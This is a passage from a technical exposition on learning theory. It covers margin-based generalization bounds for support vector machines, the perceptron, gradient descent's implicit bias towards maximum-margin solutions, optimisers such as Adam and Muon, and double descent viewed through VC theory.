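In 2003 David McAllester combined the two cases in one formula, whose square-root term shrinks with μ. The formula also had a term of order √(ln n/n), about 0.03 for 10,000 examples, that remained however wide the margin was. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) removed that term and proved a nearly matching lower bound. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds.

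In the following table, t stands for ln(e/η)/n. The figures are for n = 10,000, q = 0.01 and η = 0.05, with every unspecified constant set to 1.

| Bound | Amount added to μ | If μ = 0 | If μ = 0.02 | If μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor | √(q ln²n + t), without the root if μ = 0 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | √(q + t) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| McAllester | √(μq ln n) + q ln n + √(ln n/n + t) | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
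| Grønlund and colleagues | √(μ(q ln n + t)) + q ln n + t | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Larsen and Schalburg | √(μ(q ln(e/μ) + t)) + q ln(e/q) + t | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The true constants differ from bound to bound, so the figures show how the formulas behave and are not guarantees.

Written out in full, Larsen and Schalburg's theorem says that with probability at least 1 − η, every hyperplane and every margin γ between R/√n and R satisfy

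true error ≤ μ + c[ √(μ(q ln(e/μ) + t)) + q ln(e/q) + t ]

- **μ** is the observed fraction of points that miss the margin.
- **The square root** allows for chance variation in that fraction. For one classifier chosen in advance, a frequency near μ varies by about √(μ/n). Because the bound covers all hyperplanes, q ln(e/μ) takes the place of 1/n.
- **q ln(e/q)** remains when no point misses the margin.
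- **t** is the price of confidence, and it is small. Cutting η to a tenth adds only 0.0002 to t with 10,000 examples.

### The proof by random projection

Grønlund and colleagues prove their bound by moving the problem into a space with fewer dimensions, where a finite list of classifiers can represent all hyperplanes. The steps below take R = 1 and omit constants.

1. Multiply u and every point by the same random matrix, which maps them into k dimensions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this changes the value of u·x by more than γ/4 with a probability of only about e^(−γ²k).
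2. Round the projected u to a grid with spacing 1/√k. This changes the inner products equally little and leaves about eᵏ possible vectors, whatever the original dimension was.
3. A training point with a margin above γ now usually has a margin above γ/2, and a misclassified point usually stays below γ/2. So it is enough to compare how often margins fall below γ/2 in the sample and among new examples. Doing this for all eᵏ vectors at once adds about k/n to the bound.
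4. Choose k large enough for the exceptions to "usually" to be negligible. That takes about ln(n)/γ² dimensions, so k/n becomes q ln n.

Larsen and Schalburg noticed that the projection pushes points across the γ/2 threshold at similar rates in the training sample and among new examples, so these exceptions largely cancel. The earlier proof counted them all as loss. A point's chance of crossing depends only on its original margin, so a Rademacher argument can bound the difference between the two rates. About ln(e/μ)/γ² dimensions are then enough. With μ = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, this is about 490 instead of 920.

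### What the optimal bound leaves open

Grønlund and colleagues proved their lower bound by constructing a distribution for almost any choice of margin, sample size and μ. With a fixed positive probability, some hyperplane then has a margin error of at most μ and a true error about as high as Larsen and Schalburg's theorem permits. So a bound that holds for every hyperplane and every distribution, and uses only the margin error, the ratio q and the confidence level, can improve on that theorem only in the constant.

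On particular data, the true error can be far lower than the bound. Suppose the points are spread evenly between −1 and 1 on a line and each is labelled by its sign. There is no gap between the classes, so the margin error at margin γ is about γ, and the Rademacher bound is γ + 2/(γ√n) plus the confidence term. With 10,000 examples, the bound is lowest at γ = 0.14, where the first two terms add up to 0.28. Yet a boundary halfway between the two nearest points with opposite labels has a true error of about 1 in 20,000.

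A particular algorithm can also do better than the worst hyperplane with the same margin. Grønlund and colleagues prove a second lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm, but it is only of order q + √(μq) above μ, without logarithms. That left open whether the support vector machine itself needs the logarithm. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, proved that it does not. For the hard-margin machine without an offset, with probability at least 1 − η,

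true error ≤ 648(R²/γ² + ln(1/η))/n

where R is now the largest distance among the training points. The constant makes this a result about rates. At a margin of a tenth of the radius, the bound is below 1 only with more than about 67,000 examples.

A guarantee that covers every hyperplane must therefore include the logarithm. This is also true without margins. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026) show in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* that in two or more dimensions a hyperplane with zero training error can have a true error of order d ln(n/d)/n. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* that the support vector machine has a true error of order d/n.

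### Leaving one example out

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had bounds without logarithms by 1974, but only for the average over training samples. The simplest one counts support vectors:

expected true error with n examples ≤ expected number of support vectors with n + 1 examples, divided by n + 1

To prove this, we draw n + 1 examples, leave each one out in turn, train on the other n, and test on the one left out. The test example played no part in training, so the fraction of tests that fail, averaged over samples, equals the expected true error. Leaving out an example that is not a support vector of the full set does not change the hyperplane, which already classifies that example correctly, so a test can fail only when the omitted example is a support vector.

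Worrell warns that this guarantees nothing about a single run, since a machine with few support vectors may not have a low error. The bound is also loose. *From Margin To Sparsity* (Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson, 2000) reproduces results for 60,000 handwritten digits in which 1.6 to 4.6 per cent of the training points were support vectors, depending on the digit, while the test errors were between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent.

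Vapnik's other bound replaces the number of support vectors with R²/γ². For hyperplanes through the origin, the proof uses the weights λᵢ in w = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, which add up to ‖w‖² = 1/γ². Suppose the machine misclassifies the i-th point when that point is left out of training. Putting the point back must raise y(w·x) there from at most 0 to at least 1, which requires w to change by at least 1/R. A point with weight λᵢ can change w by at most λᵢR, so λᵢ must be at least 1/R². Since the weights add up to 1/γ², at most R²/γ² points can be misclassified when left out.

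*Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) gives a related inequality that needs no assumption about how the data arose. It bounds the errors on a held-out set by the increase in ‖w‖² when that set is added to the training data.

The radius and margin can give a much better bound than the number of support vectors. Graepel and colleagues describe data on two parallel lines √2 apart, inside a ball of radius 1. Every training point lies on the edge of the gap and can be a support vector, so the bound based on the number of support vectors may be useless, but R²/γ² is only 2.

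If R²/γ² is typically 100, the expected true error with 10,000 examples is at most about 0.01. Markov's inequality gives a bound that holds with 95 per cent confidence, but it is 20 times larger, and at about 0.2 it is hardly better than the Rademacher bound.

Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, tried to get both high confidence and the faster rate by claiming that at most R²/γ² support vectors are essential, meaning that deleting any one of them changes the hyperplane. The points (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1 are a counterexample, because all three are essential but R²/γ² is 1.01. The 2026 proof does not rely on this claim.

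### The perceptron's better guarantee

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, starts with w = 0 and goes through the training points repeatedly, adding yᵢxᵢ to w whenever it misclassifies a point, until it completes a pass without mistakes. It does not maximise the margin, but Novikoff's theorem from the early 1960s limits its total number of mistakes to R²/γ², where γ is the widest margin any hyperplane achieves on the data.

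The proof resembles the one for shattering with a margin. Let u be the unit vector of the maximum-margin hyperplane. Each mistake raises u·w by at least γ, so after m mistakes ‖w‖ is at least mγ. Each mistake also adds at most R² to ‖w‖², because the point was misclassified, so ‖w‖ is at most R√m. Together, these bounds give m ≤ R²/γ².

The final classifier thus depends on at most R²/γ² examples, and it classifies all the others correctly. Graepel and colleagues turn this into a bound on true error. If m examples determine a classifier with a true error above ε, the chance that it gets the other n − m right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. Allowing for every choice of m examples out of n, and for every possible m, gives

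true error ≤ [ln(n choose m) + ln n + ln(1/η)]/(n − m)

With n = 10,000, m = 100 and η = 0.05, this bound is 0.057. For the same margin, the 1998 fat-shattering bound on the support vector machine is about 119, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Graepel and colleagues calculate that for the digit 0, with R²/γ² at about 600, the fat-shattering bound would fall to 0.112 only with more than 410 million examples.

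The perceptron had this better guarantee even though its own margin may be much narrower than the one in the formula. The guarantee holds if some hyperplane separates the data with a wide margin, and the learner does not have to find that hyperplane. This weakens the case for maximising the margin, since the bounds of the time gave no reason to prefer the support vector machine's hyperplane to the perceptron's.

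But a better guarantee did not mean fewer errors. On the 60,000 digits, Graepel and colleagues also applied their formula to both machines using the number of training points each solution depended on. The perceptron had the smaller error bound for all ten digits, between 6.0 and 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.6 to 19.6 per cent for the support vector machine. However, the support vector machine had the lower test error on five digits, the perceptron had the lower error on one, and they tied on four.

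Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020) also improved the perceptron's guarantee, removing the logarithmic factor by using the limit on the perceptron's mistakes instead of the faulty count of support vectors. With 10,000 examples and a margin of a tenth of the radius, the perceptron's bound falls to 0.031. The support vector machine now has a bound with the same rate, but its constant of 648 makes it useless at this sample size, so the Rademacher bound of 0.22 is still better.

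## How gradient descent comes to maximise a margin

Gradient descent changes a classifier's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers a loss fastest. The usual losses have no term for the margin, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent still leads a linear classifier to the hard-margin solution whenever the data are separable. Researchers use the term "implicit bias" for a preference like this, which comes from the algorithm and not from the loss.

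### A loss without a minimum

Take linear classifiers sign(w·x) without an offset. The logistic loss of a training point is

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x)))

The loss is large for a badly misclassified point and falls towards zero as y(w·x) grows. Once y(w·x) is well above zero, it is almost exactly exp(−y(w·x)).

Suppose w separates the data, so that y(w·x) is positive at every training point. Replacing w with 2w doubles these values and lowers the loss at every point, but gives the same classifier. No finite w therefore minimises the total loss, and gradient descent drives the loss to zero only by making w longer without limit. The classifier depends only on the direction in which w grows.

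Each step adds to w a sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, in which the weight of the i-th point is roughly exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ)). The value yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is the point's distance from the hyperplane multiplied by ‖w‖, so as w gets longer, small differences in distance become large differences in weight. When ‖w‖ is 20, a point at distance 1.5 has a weight about 22,000 times smaller than a point at distance 1. Nearly all further growth then comes from the nearest points, and w approaches a sum of their vectors yᵢxᵢ with positive coefficients. The hard-margin solution also has this form, and because its problem is convex, no other direction does.

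That argument assumes that the direction of w settles down at all. Soudry and colleagues prove that it does, and that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the hard-margin solution. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than ln ln t for the rest. The logarithm comes from matching two rates. If w is ŵ ln t, the nearest points have y(w·x) = ln t and a pull of exp(−ln t) = 1/t, and ŵ ln t also grows by about ŵ/t per step. The starting point makes no difference to the limit, and neither does the step size if it is small enough for training to converge.

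The exponential tail of the loss is essential for reaching the maximum margin. If the loss instead falls like 1/u, where u is y(w·x), each point's pull on w falls like 1/u². A point 1.5 times as far from the boundary as the nearest one then has 44 per cent of the nearest point's pull, however long w becomes, so the nearest points never determine the direction of w on their own. Soudry and colleagues report follow-up work showing that losses with such polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum margin.

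### Two points in the plane

Let the training points be (1, 3) with label +1 and (−1, 1) with label −1, so that the vectors yx are (1, 3) and (1, −1). Among lines through the origin, the vertical axis has the widest margin, with both points at distance 1. The hard-margin solution is

ŵ = (1, 0) = ¼(1, 3) + ¾(1, −1)

Start at w = 0 and take very small steps, using the exponential loss exp(−y(w·x)) to keep the formulas short. Both pulls are 1 at first, so w sets off in the direction (1, 3) + (1, −1) = (2, 2), which is 45° away from ŵ. The boundary for that direction passes straight through the point (−1, 1). This point now has the stronger pull and turns w back. The second coordinate of w changes at the rate

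e^(−w₁) · (3e^(−3w₂) − e^(w₂))

which is zero when w₂ = (ln 3)/4 ≈ 0.27. There w₂ settles, while w₁ keeps growing like ln(1.75t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. The pulls of the two points end up in the ratio 1 to 3, the same as their coefficients ¼ and ¾ in the hard-margin solution.

| Time t | Total loss | Angle between w and ŵ | Margin (widest possible: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
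| 10 | 0.09 | 5.4° | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2.1° | 0.96 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1° | 0.98 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.6° | 0.99 |

The angle only halves as time increases from a thousand units to a million, and halves again by a trillion. A third point at (2, 0) with label +1 would not change the limit. It lies twice as far from the boundary as the others, so its contribution to the gradient falls like 1/t², and the total it adds to w is finite.

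Adding an offset b changes the result slightly. The usual method is to give every point an extra coordinate equal to 1, whose weight is b. Gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² in the limit, whereas a support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone. On the two points above, the support vector machine with an offset has a margin of 1.41, while the margin from gradient descent tends to 1.18.

### Slow convergence and early progress

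The rates in the example hold for almost every separable dataset. The loss falls like 1/t, while the shortfall in the margin and the error in the direction shrink only like 1/ln t. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, gives a short derivation of the rates for the loss and the length of w. Suppose all points lie within distance 1 of the origin, let L be the average exponential loss, and let the steps be infinitely small.

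1. The negative gradient of L is the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, each multiplied by its pull. Each vector has a component of at least γ in the maximum-margin direction and a length of at most 1, so the length of the gradient lies between γL and L.
2. Gradient descent lowers L at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which lies between γ²L² and L². So 1/L grows at a rate between γ² and 1, and L falls like 1/t.
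3. No point can have a loss below exp(−‖w‖). So ‖w‖ is at least ln(1/L), which is at least ln(γ²t).

Novikoff's theorem on the perceptron rests on the same fact as the first step.

The direction of w can improve quickly at the start even though it converges slowly in the limit. In the two-point example, the angle has already fallen from 45° to about 5° by t = 10. In Bao's simulations, w also turns most of the way towards the maximum-margin direction long before it reaches its final length. He proves that w becomes roughly aligned much sooner than the logarithmic rate suggests, but the guarantee typically covers only cosines up to about √γ. For a margin of 0.1, this gives an angle of about 72°, compared with 84° from the classical perceptron argument.

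As ‖w‖ grows, the loss on new examples can rise even while the error rate falls, which can mislead anyone monitoring training. Even the best hyperplane will misclassify some new examples, and their loss grows in proportion to ‖w‖. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which their theorem does not cover, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Between epochs (passes through the data) 50 and 4,000, the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the error rate on the same images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. They recommend using the error rate rather than the loss to decide when to stop training.

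### Squared loss and the minimum-norm solution

Gradient descent behaves differently with the squared loss, Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². This loss reaches zero at any finite w for which w·xᵢ equals the label yᵢ (+1 or −1) at every training point. Infinitely many such weight vectors exist if there are more dimensions than examples and no example is a linear combination of the others.

Every gradient step adds a combination of the training points to w, so if w starts at zero, it remains such a combination. Only one exact solution has that form. Any other differs from it by a vector perpendicular to all the training points and is therefore longer, by Pythagoras. Gradient descent from zero thus converges to the minimum-norm solution. If the starting vector has a part perpendicular to the data, gradient descent reaches a different solution, because that part never changes. With the logistic loss that part also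 remains, but w eventually grows so long that it has no effect on the direction of w.

Since y is +1 or −1, the condition w·x = y is the same as y(w·x) = 1. The minimum-norm solution therefore solves

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = 1 for every i

and the hard-margin problem without an offset is the same except that it has ≥ in place of =. The solutions coincide if every training point lies on the edge of the gap, as both do in the two-point example.

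The squared-loss and hard-margin solutions can also be far apart. Suppose the data are (1, 0) with label +1 and (−3, −1) with label −1. The hard-margin solution is w = (1, 0), with a margin of 1, and y(w·x) is 3 at the second point. Under the squared loss, this counts as an error of 2, although the point is well on the correct side. Fitting both points with a value of exactly 1 requires w = (1, −2), which has a margin of only 0.45.

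### When every training point is a support vector

In enough dimensions, the two solutions are usually the same. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, start from the dual problem, in which w = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ and no λᵢ may be negative. Without that restriction, the dual problem becomes a set of linear equations whose solution gives the minimum-norm w. If no λᵢ in that solution is negative, it also solves the original problem. In the last example the λᵢ are 7 and −2, so the solutions differ.

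An equivalent test is to leave out one point and find the minimum-norm solution for the others. If y(w·x) is at least 1 for the omitted point under this solution, that point need not be a support vector. All the points are support vectors exactly when each one has a value below 1 when it is left out.

The test also gives a rough estimate of how many dimensions are enough. Suppose that all coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and that the labels have nothing to do with them. With d much larger than n, the points are nearly perpendicular to one another and have length of about √d, so the solution for the other points has a squared length of about n/d. Its value at the omitted point is then normally distributed with standard deviation √(n/d). The largest of n such values is typically about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which stays below 1 if

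d > 2n ln n

Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that this is the threshold for normally distributed features, and their experiments found the same threshold for a wide range of other distributions. It is about 13,800 dimensions for 1,000 examples and 184,000 for 10,000. Most points become support vectors at far fewer dimensions. About 99.8 per cent are support vectors when d is ten times n, according to a formula of Buhot and Gordon quoted by Hsu and colleagues.

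If the features have unequal variances, their number, d, overstates the effective dimension. A sufficient condition then replaces d with the total variance divided by the largest variance. For example, if one of a million features accounts for half the total variance, this ratio is 2.

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues discovered the effect in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) and used it to study test error. The bound based on the number of support vectors is useless when every training point is a support vector, but they found settings in which such a machine still classifies new cases well. Above the threshold, gradient descent from zero reaches the hard-margin solution with either squared or logistic loss, so the choice between them does not affect the final linear classifier.

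### From linear classifiers to networks

The output of a network f(θ; x) is not linear in its parameters θ, so the theorem for linear classifiers does not apply. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended it to networks in which multiplying all parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c:

f(cθ; x) = c^L · f(θ; x)

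A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c^L. One example is a network with the common ReLU activation function, max(0, z), and no bias terms (the constants that many networks add inside each unit), for which L is the number of layers. In a two-layer network of this kind, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by four, because each layer contributes a factor of two.

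Longer parameter vectors inflate the output without changing the classifier, so Lyu and Li divide by the length and study the normalised margin:

minimum over the training points of yf(θ; x) / ‖θ‖^L

For a linear classifier, L is 1 and this is the ordinary margin γ. For a deeper network, it measures the output relative to the size of the parameters, not the distance from a point to the boundary.

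Their theorem covers the logistic loss and others with an exponential tail. It applies once the training loss has fallen below a threshold that guarantees zero training error. From then on:

- The loss tends to zero and the parameters grow without limit.
- A smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and its difference from the normalised margin tends to zero.
- Any direction that the parameters approach is that of a stationary point of the problem "minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i".

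For the exponential loss, the smoothed margin is ln(1/loss) divided by ‖θ‖^L, where the loss is summed over the training points. The proof splits each movement of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it. Lengthening θ cannot lower the smoothed margin, because the nearest points then dominate the loss more. Turning θ raises it, because gradient descent turns θ only in directions that lower the loss. The theorem holds for ReLU networks if the steps are infinitely small, and for ordinary steps if the activation function is smooth.

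A stationary point satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for a maximum margin, but for a network these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, take the network f(θ; x) = θ₁²x₁ + θ₂²x₂, which is homogeneous of order 2, and a single training point (1, 2) with label +1. The widest normalised margin is 2, at θ = (0, 1). If training starts with θ₂ = 0, the gradient for θ₂ stays zero and the parameters grow in the direction (1, 0), which satisfies the first-order conditions but has a margin of only 1. Any other starting value of θ₂ eventually leads to the wider margin in this example, but Lyu and Li point out that, without further assumptions about the network, a limit with less than the widest margin cannot be ruled out.

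They also show that the limit is a support vector machine, at least for smooth networks. Its features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter, and its kernel is the inner product of these derivatives at the final direction of θ. The trained network has the widest margin of all classifiers built on those features. But the features, and therefore the kernel, are determined by training.

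In Lyu and Li's experiments on the MNIST handwritten digits, the normalised margin of a convolutional network kept rising after the training error had reached zero. With a constant step size, the margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. It reached 0.0012 when they increased the step size as the loss fell. This continued growth gives some support to Lee and Cherkassky's view that large networks follow the low-capacity strategy.

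The margin also rose in a network with bias terms, a type of network the theorem excludes. When all the parameters of a two-layer network double, a bias added to the output doubles, while the rest of the output grows fourfold. Such a network is nearly homogeneous once its parameters are large, so similar behaviour is plausible. Cai and co-authors studied gradient descent on certain non-homogeneous networks in 2025.

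### Fixed features and learned features

For very wide two-layer networks, Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, identify which margin training maximises. Write the network as

f(x) = Σ aⱼ max(0, vⱼ·x)

where the vectors vⱼ determine the hidden units and the numbers aⱼ are the output weights. If training changes only the output weights, the hidden units are fixed features and the classifier is linear in a. Gradient descent then converges to the maximum margin relative to the length of a. As the number of random hidden units grows, this becomes a support vector machine with a fixed kernel.

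When training changes both layers, the norm is different. Multiplying aⱼ by a positive number and dividing vⱼ by it leaves the output unchanged. The squared length aⱼ² + ‖vⱼ‖² is smallest when the two parts are equal, and it is then 2|aⱼ|‖vⱼ‖. So the shortest parameter vector for a given function is the one that minimises

Σ |aⱼ|‖vⱼ‖

This adds up the sizes of the units instead of their squares. In the limit of infinitely many units it becomes the variation norm.

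Suppose one hidden unit of size 1 has the same effect as four similar units of size ¼. The sum of squares is 1 for the single unit and ¼ for the four, so minimising the fixed-feature norm strongly favours using many small units. The sum of sizes is 1 in both cases, so minimising the variation norm allows solutions with few units. In Chizat and Bach's plots, training only the output layer gives smooth, curved boundaries, while training both layers gives boundaries made of straight pieces. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Wang, 2026) describes the same contrast for rules that assign medical treatments, where kernel methods tend to fit smoother functions and fully trained networks can adapt more locally.

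The variation norm helps when only a few directions in the data matter. In one of Chizat and Bach's experiments, the first two coordinates placed each point in one of nine randomly labelled clusters, and the other coordinates were noise. A network can align its hidden units with the two useful coordinates, so its margin need not shrink as the number of noise coordinates grows. The fixed-kernel machine has no such guarantee, and it made more test errors in the higher-dimensional experiments.

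Chizat and Bach's theorem is stronger than Lyu and Li's in one respect, because the limit is the widest margin in this norm and not merely a stationary point. However, it assumes that the network is infinitely wide, that the initial hidden units cover all directions, and that the direction of training converges. Chizat and Bach do not prove this convergence. The main proof also requires a smooth activation function, such as the square of ReLU, and gives no estimate of how long training takes.

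A single training run can show both kinds of behaviour. If the initial weights are very large and the steps suitably small, the parameters at first change little relative to their size, so the output is almost linear in those changes, which researchers call the lazy regime. In one such run, the classifier first approached the support vector solution for the kernel given by the network's derivatives at the start. It approached the maximum margin in the variation norm only later, once the hidden units had moved far enough. The stopping time therefore affects which of the two margins the network nearly maximises.

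### Other optimisers, other margins

Ordinary gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given Euclidean length. Measuring the size of a step differently leads to a different algorithm and a different margin. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, in effect changes one weight at a time, and with small enough steps it maximises the margin relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values.

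Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for large networks, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so all parameters tend to move by similar amounts. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that Adam favours a wide margin relative to the largest absolute value of any parameter.

Gradient descent and Adam can reach different margins on the same data, such as the two points (1, 3) with label +1 and (−1, −3) with label −1. Gradient descent from zero moves w in the direction (1, 3), which gives a Euclidean margin of 3.16. Adam moves both coordinates equally, in the direction (1, 1), which gives a margin of 2.83. However, if no coordinate of w may exceed 1, (1, 1) is the vector that maximises y(w·x) at both points. The margin theorem's limit, R²/γ², uses the Euclidean margin, so it may be higher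 with Adam than with gradient descent.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights of each layer as a matrix. It replaces an average of recent gradients with a matrix that has the same singular directions but stretches all of them equally. Gronich and Vardi show that Muon's margin is measured relative to the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1.

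Like Lyu and Li's theorem, these results concern stationary points. They require a smooth homogeneous network, a step size that decreases over time, and parameters whose direction converges to one with a positive margin. Gronich and Vardi's analysis of Adam leaves out the small constant that practitioners add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An earlier analysis of Adam without momentum kept the constant and found a bias towards the Euclidean margin, because the gradients eventually become so small that the constant dominates. Training normally stops long before that point, so the analysis without the constant is probably the better guide to practice.

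Even the choice of norm may not determine which classifier training produces. If the only training point is (1, 0) with label +1, every w = (1, s) with s between −1 and 1 has the same margin relative to its largest coordinate. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, study this problem for the spectral norm, using an idealised form of Muon and linear classifiers of matrices with some wrong training labels. Either this method or gradient descent can have the lower test error in the limit, depending on how the noise is arranged. They also prove that one step of the idealised Muon can fit every training label and classify new cases well, and that further training towards the maximum spectral margin can increase the test error.

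The following table compares the hard-margin support vector machine with networks trained on the logistic loss.

| | Support vector machine | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Minimise ½‖w‖² with every training point outside the gap | Minimise a loss that does not mention the margin |
| Uniqueness | One hyperplane for each kernel | Possibly many stationary points, so the starting weights can matter |
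| Norm | Euclidean length of w in the feature space | Euclidean length of all parameters for gradient descent, which becomes the variation norm in wide two-layer networks; other norms for Adam and Muon |
| Features | Fixed by the choice of kernel | Learned in training, unless only the output layer changes or training stays in the lazy regime |
| Time to reach the solution | Finite, to any chosen precision | Reached only in the limit; the margin's shortfall shrinks like 1/ln t for linear classifiers, and Chizat and Bach's theorem gives no rate for wide networks |

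## Double descent and the VC bound in support vector machines and networks

A network's margin and its accuracy on new data can both keep growing after its training error reaches zero, particularly if the network gets larger. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained models of increasing size on the same data. Test error often fell, rose to a peak near the size at which a model could first fit the training data perfectly, and then fell again. They called this size the interpolation threshold and the overall pattern double descent.

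The first fall in test error and the rise after it form the textbook U-shaped curve, in which small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise in the sample. The second fall was surprising, because larger models have lower test error even though every model past the threshold has zero training error. In these experiments, the best model past the threshold typically beat the best model from before the peak.

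One experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits and random Fourier features, each of which is a wave with a random direction and frequency. Training adjusted only the weights on the features, by least squares, and took the minimum-norm solution when several fitted the data exactly. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak. A machine with a Gaussian kernel, which is the limit of infinitely many such features, did better than any finite number of them.

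For a two-layer network trained on 4,000 images of digits in ten classes, the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden units), one for each combination of image and class. By the same count, a network trained on ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, would need a billion parameters to reach the threshold. Belkin and his co-authors noted that many ImageNet networks were smaller than this and so belonged on the U-shaped part of the curve.

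Researchers observed double descent before it had a name. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it to at least 1989, and *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* points to 1990s work in which physicists trained linear classifiers with the pseudoinverse, the minimum-norm least-squares method.

### The apparent conflict with VC theory

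Hyperplanes on N features have a VC dimension of N + 1, so the capacity term of the VC bound rises with every added feature. A falling training error can offset this increase until the error reaches zero at the interpolation threshold, after which the bound can only rise. Structural risk minimisation over these classes would therefore never choose a model beyond the threshold.

Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2022), in *Do We Really Need a New Theory to Understand the Double-Descent?*, show the same problem with Rademacher complexity. They fitted polynomials to eight points, with a slight preference for smooth curves. The complexity of the class rose steadily with the degree, and a bound based on it selected degree 2, the bottom of the U. The second descent reached its minimum at degree 16.

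Double descent does not contradict the VC bound. The bound is an upper limit that has to hold for every distribution, as *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* points out, and the error can fall while the bound rises. But a rising bound cannot explain why the error falls. Belkin and his co-authors also doubted that margins could explain it. They accepted that a larger class may contain a classifier with a wider margin, but wrote that margin theory "does not predict the second descent" and does not apply to regression.

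Their own explanation was based on the norm of the solution. When there are exactly as many features as examples, usually only one weight vector fits the data exactly, and its norm may be very large. Adding features allows more exact solutions, and the smallest norm among them can be much lower. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, raising the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the norm (scaled by √N) from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

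A simple case shows how sharp the peak in the norm can be. Suppose that every feature of every example is +1 or −1, decided by a fair coin, and that n labels are coin tosses too. When N is well above n, the minimum-norm solution has

‖w‖² ≈ n/(N − n)

approximately. With 800 examples, this is 8 for 900 features, 1 for 1,600 and 0.67 for 2,000. The denominator approaches zero at the threshold because the 800 feature vectors are then close to being linearly dependent, and fitting arbitrary labels to nearly dependent vectors takes very large weights.

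### Lee and Cherkassky's explanation

Lee and Cherkassky argue that VC theory explains double descent. In the first descent, they say, a larger model lowers the training error but raises the VC dimension, and the best size balances the two, as in the fixed-capacity strategy. The second descent is the low-capacity strategy, in which training error stays at zero while the VC dimension falls. This can happen without anyone intending it, and in large networks they attribute the small norm of the weights to features of gradient training such as small initial weights and renormalisation.

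They use a version of the VC bound in which the capacity term depends on the training error:

true error ≤ training error + (ε/2)(1 + √(1 + 4 × training error/ε))

where ε = (a₁/n)[h(ln(a₂n/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)]

When the training error is zero, the right-hand side is ε. For a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 2, this is the alternative bound from the discussion of the low-capacity strategy. Lee and Cherkassky say that critics of VC theory have overlooked this bound.

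The change of formula does not produce a second descent by itself, however. If h is N + 1, ε also rises with N. The second descent comes from their estimate of h, which is the margin theorem's limit for points in a ball of radius 1:

h ≈ min(‖w‖², N) + 1

For small models, N is smaller than ‖w‖², so the estimate rises with each added feature. Beyond the threshold, ‖w‖² is smaller, and the estimate falls as features are added.

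### Digits 5 and 8

Lee and Cherkassky tested this on distinguishing the digits 5 and 8, with 800 training images and 2,000 test images. They computed N random features of each image, using either random Fourier features or random ReLU features. On these features they trained one linear classifier by least squares and another as a soft-margin support vector machine with C = 64. For each N they recorded the training error, the test error and ‖w‖², and computed the VC bound.

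The least-squares classifier reached zero training error at about 800 features, one for each training image, since an exact fit requires solving 800 equations, which generally takes 800 unknowns. A support vector machine only has to put each image on the correct side of the decision boundary, and it did so at about 100 features. According to Lee and Cherkassky, this happened when the number of features equalled the number of support vectors.

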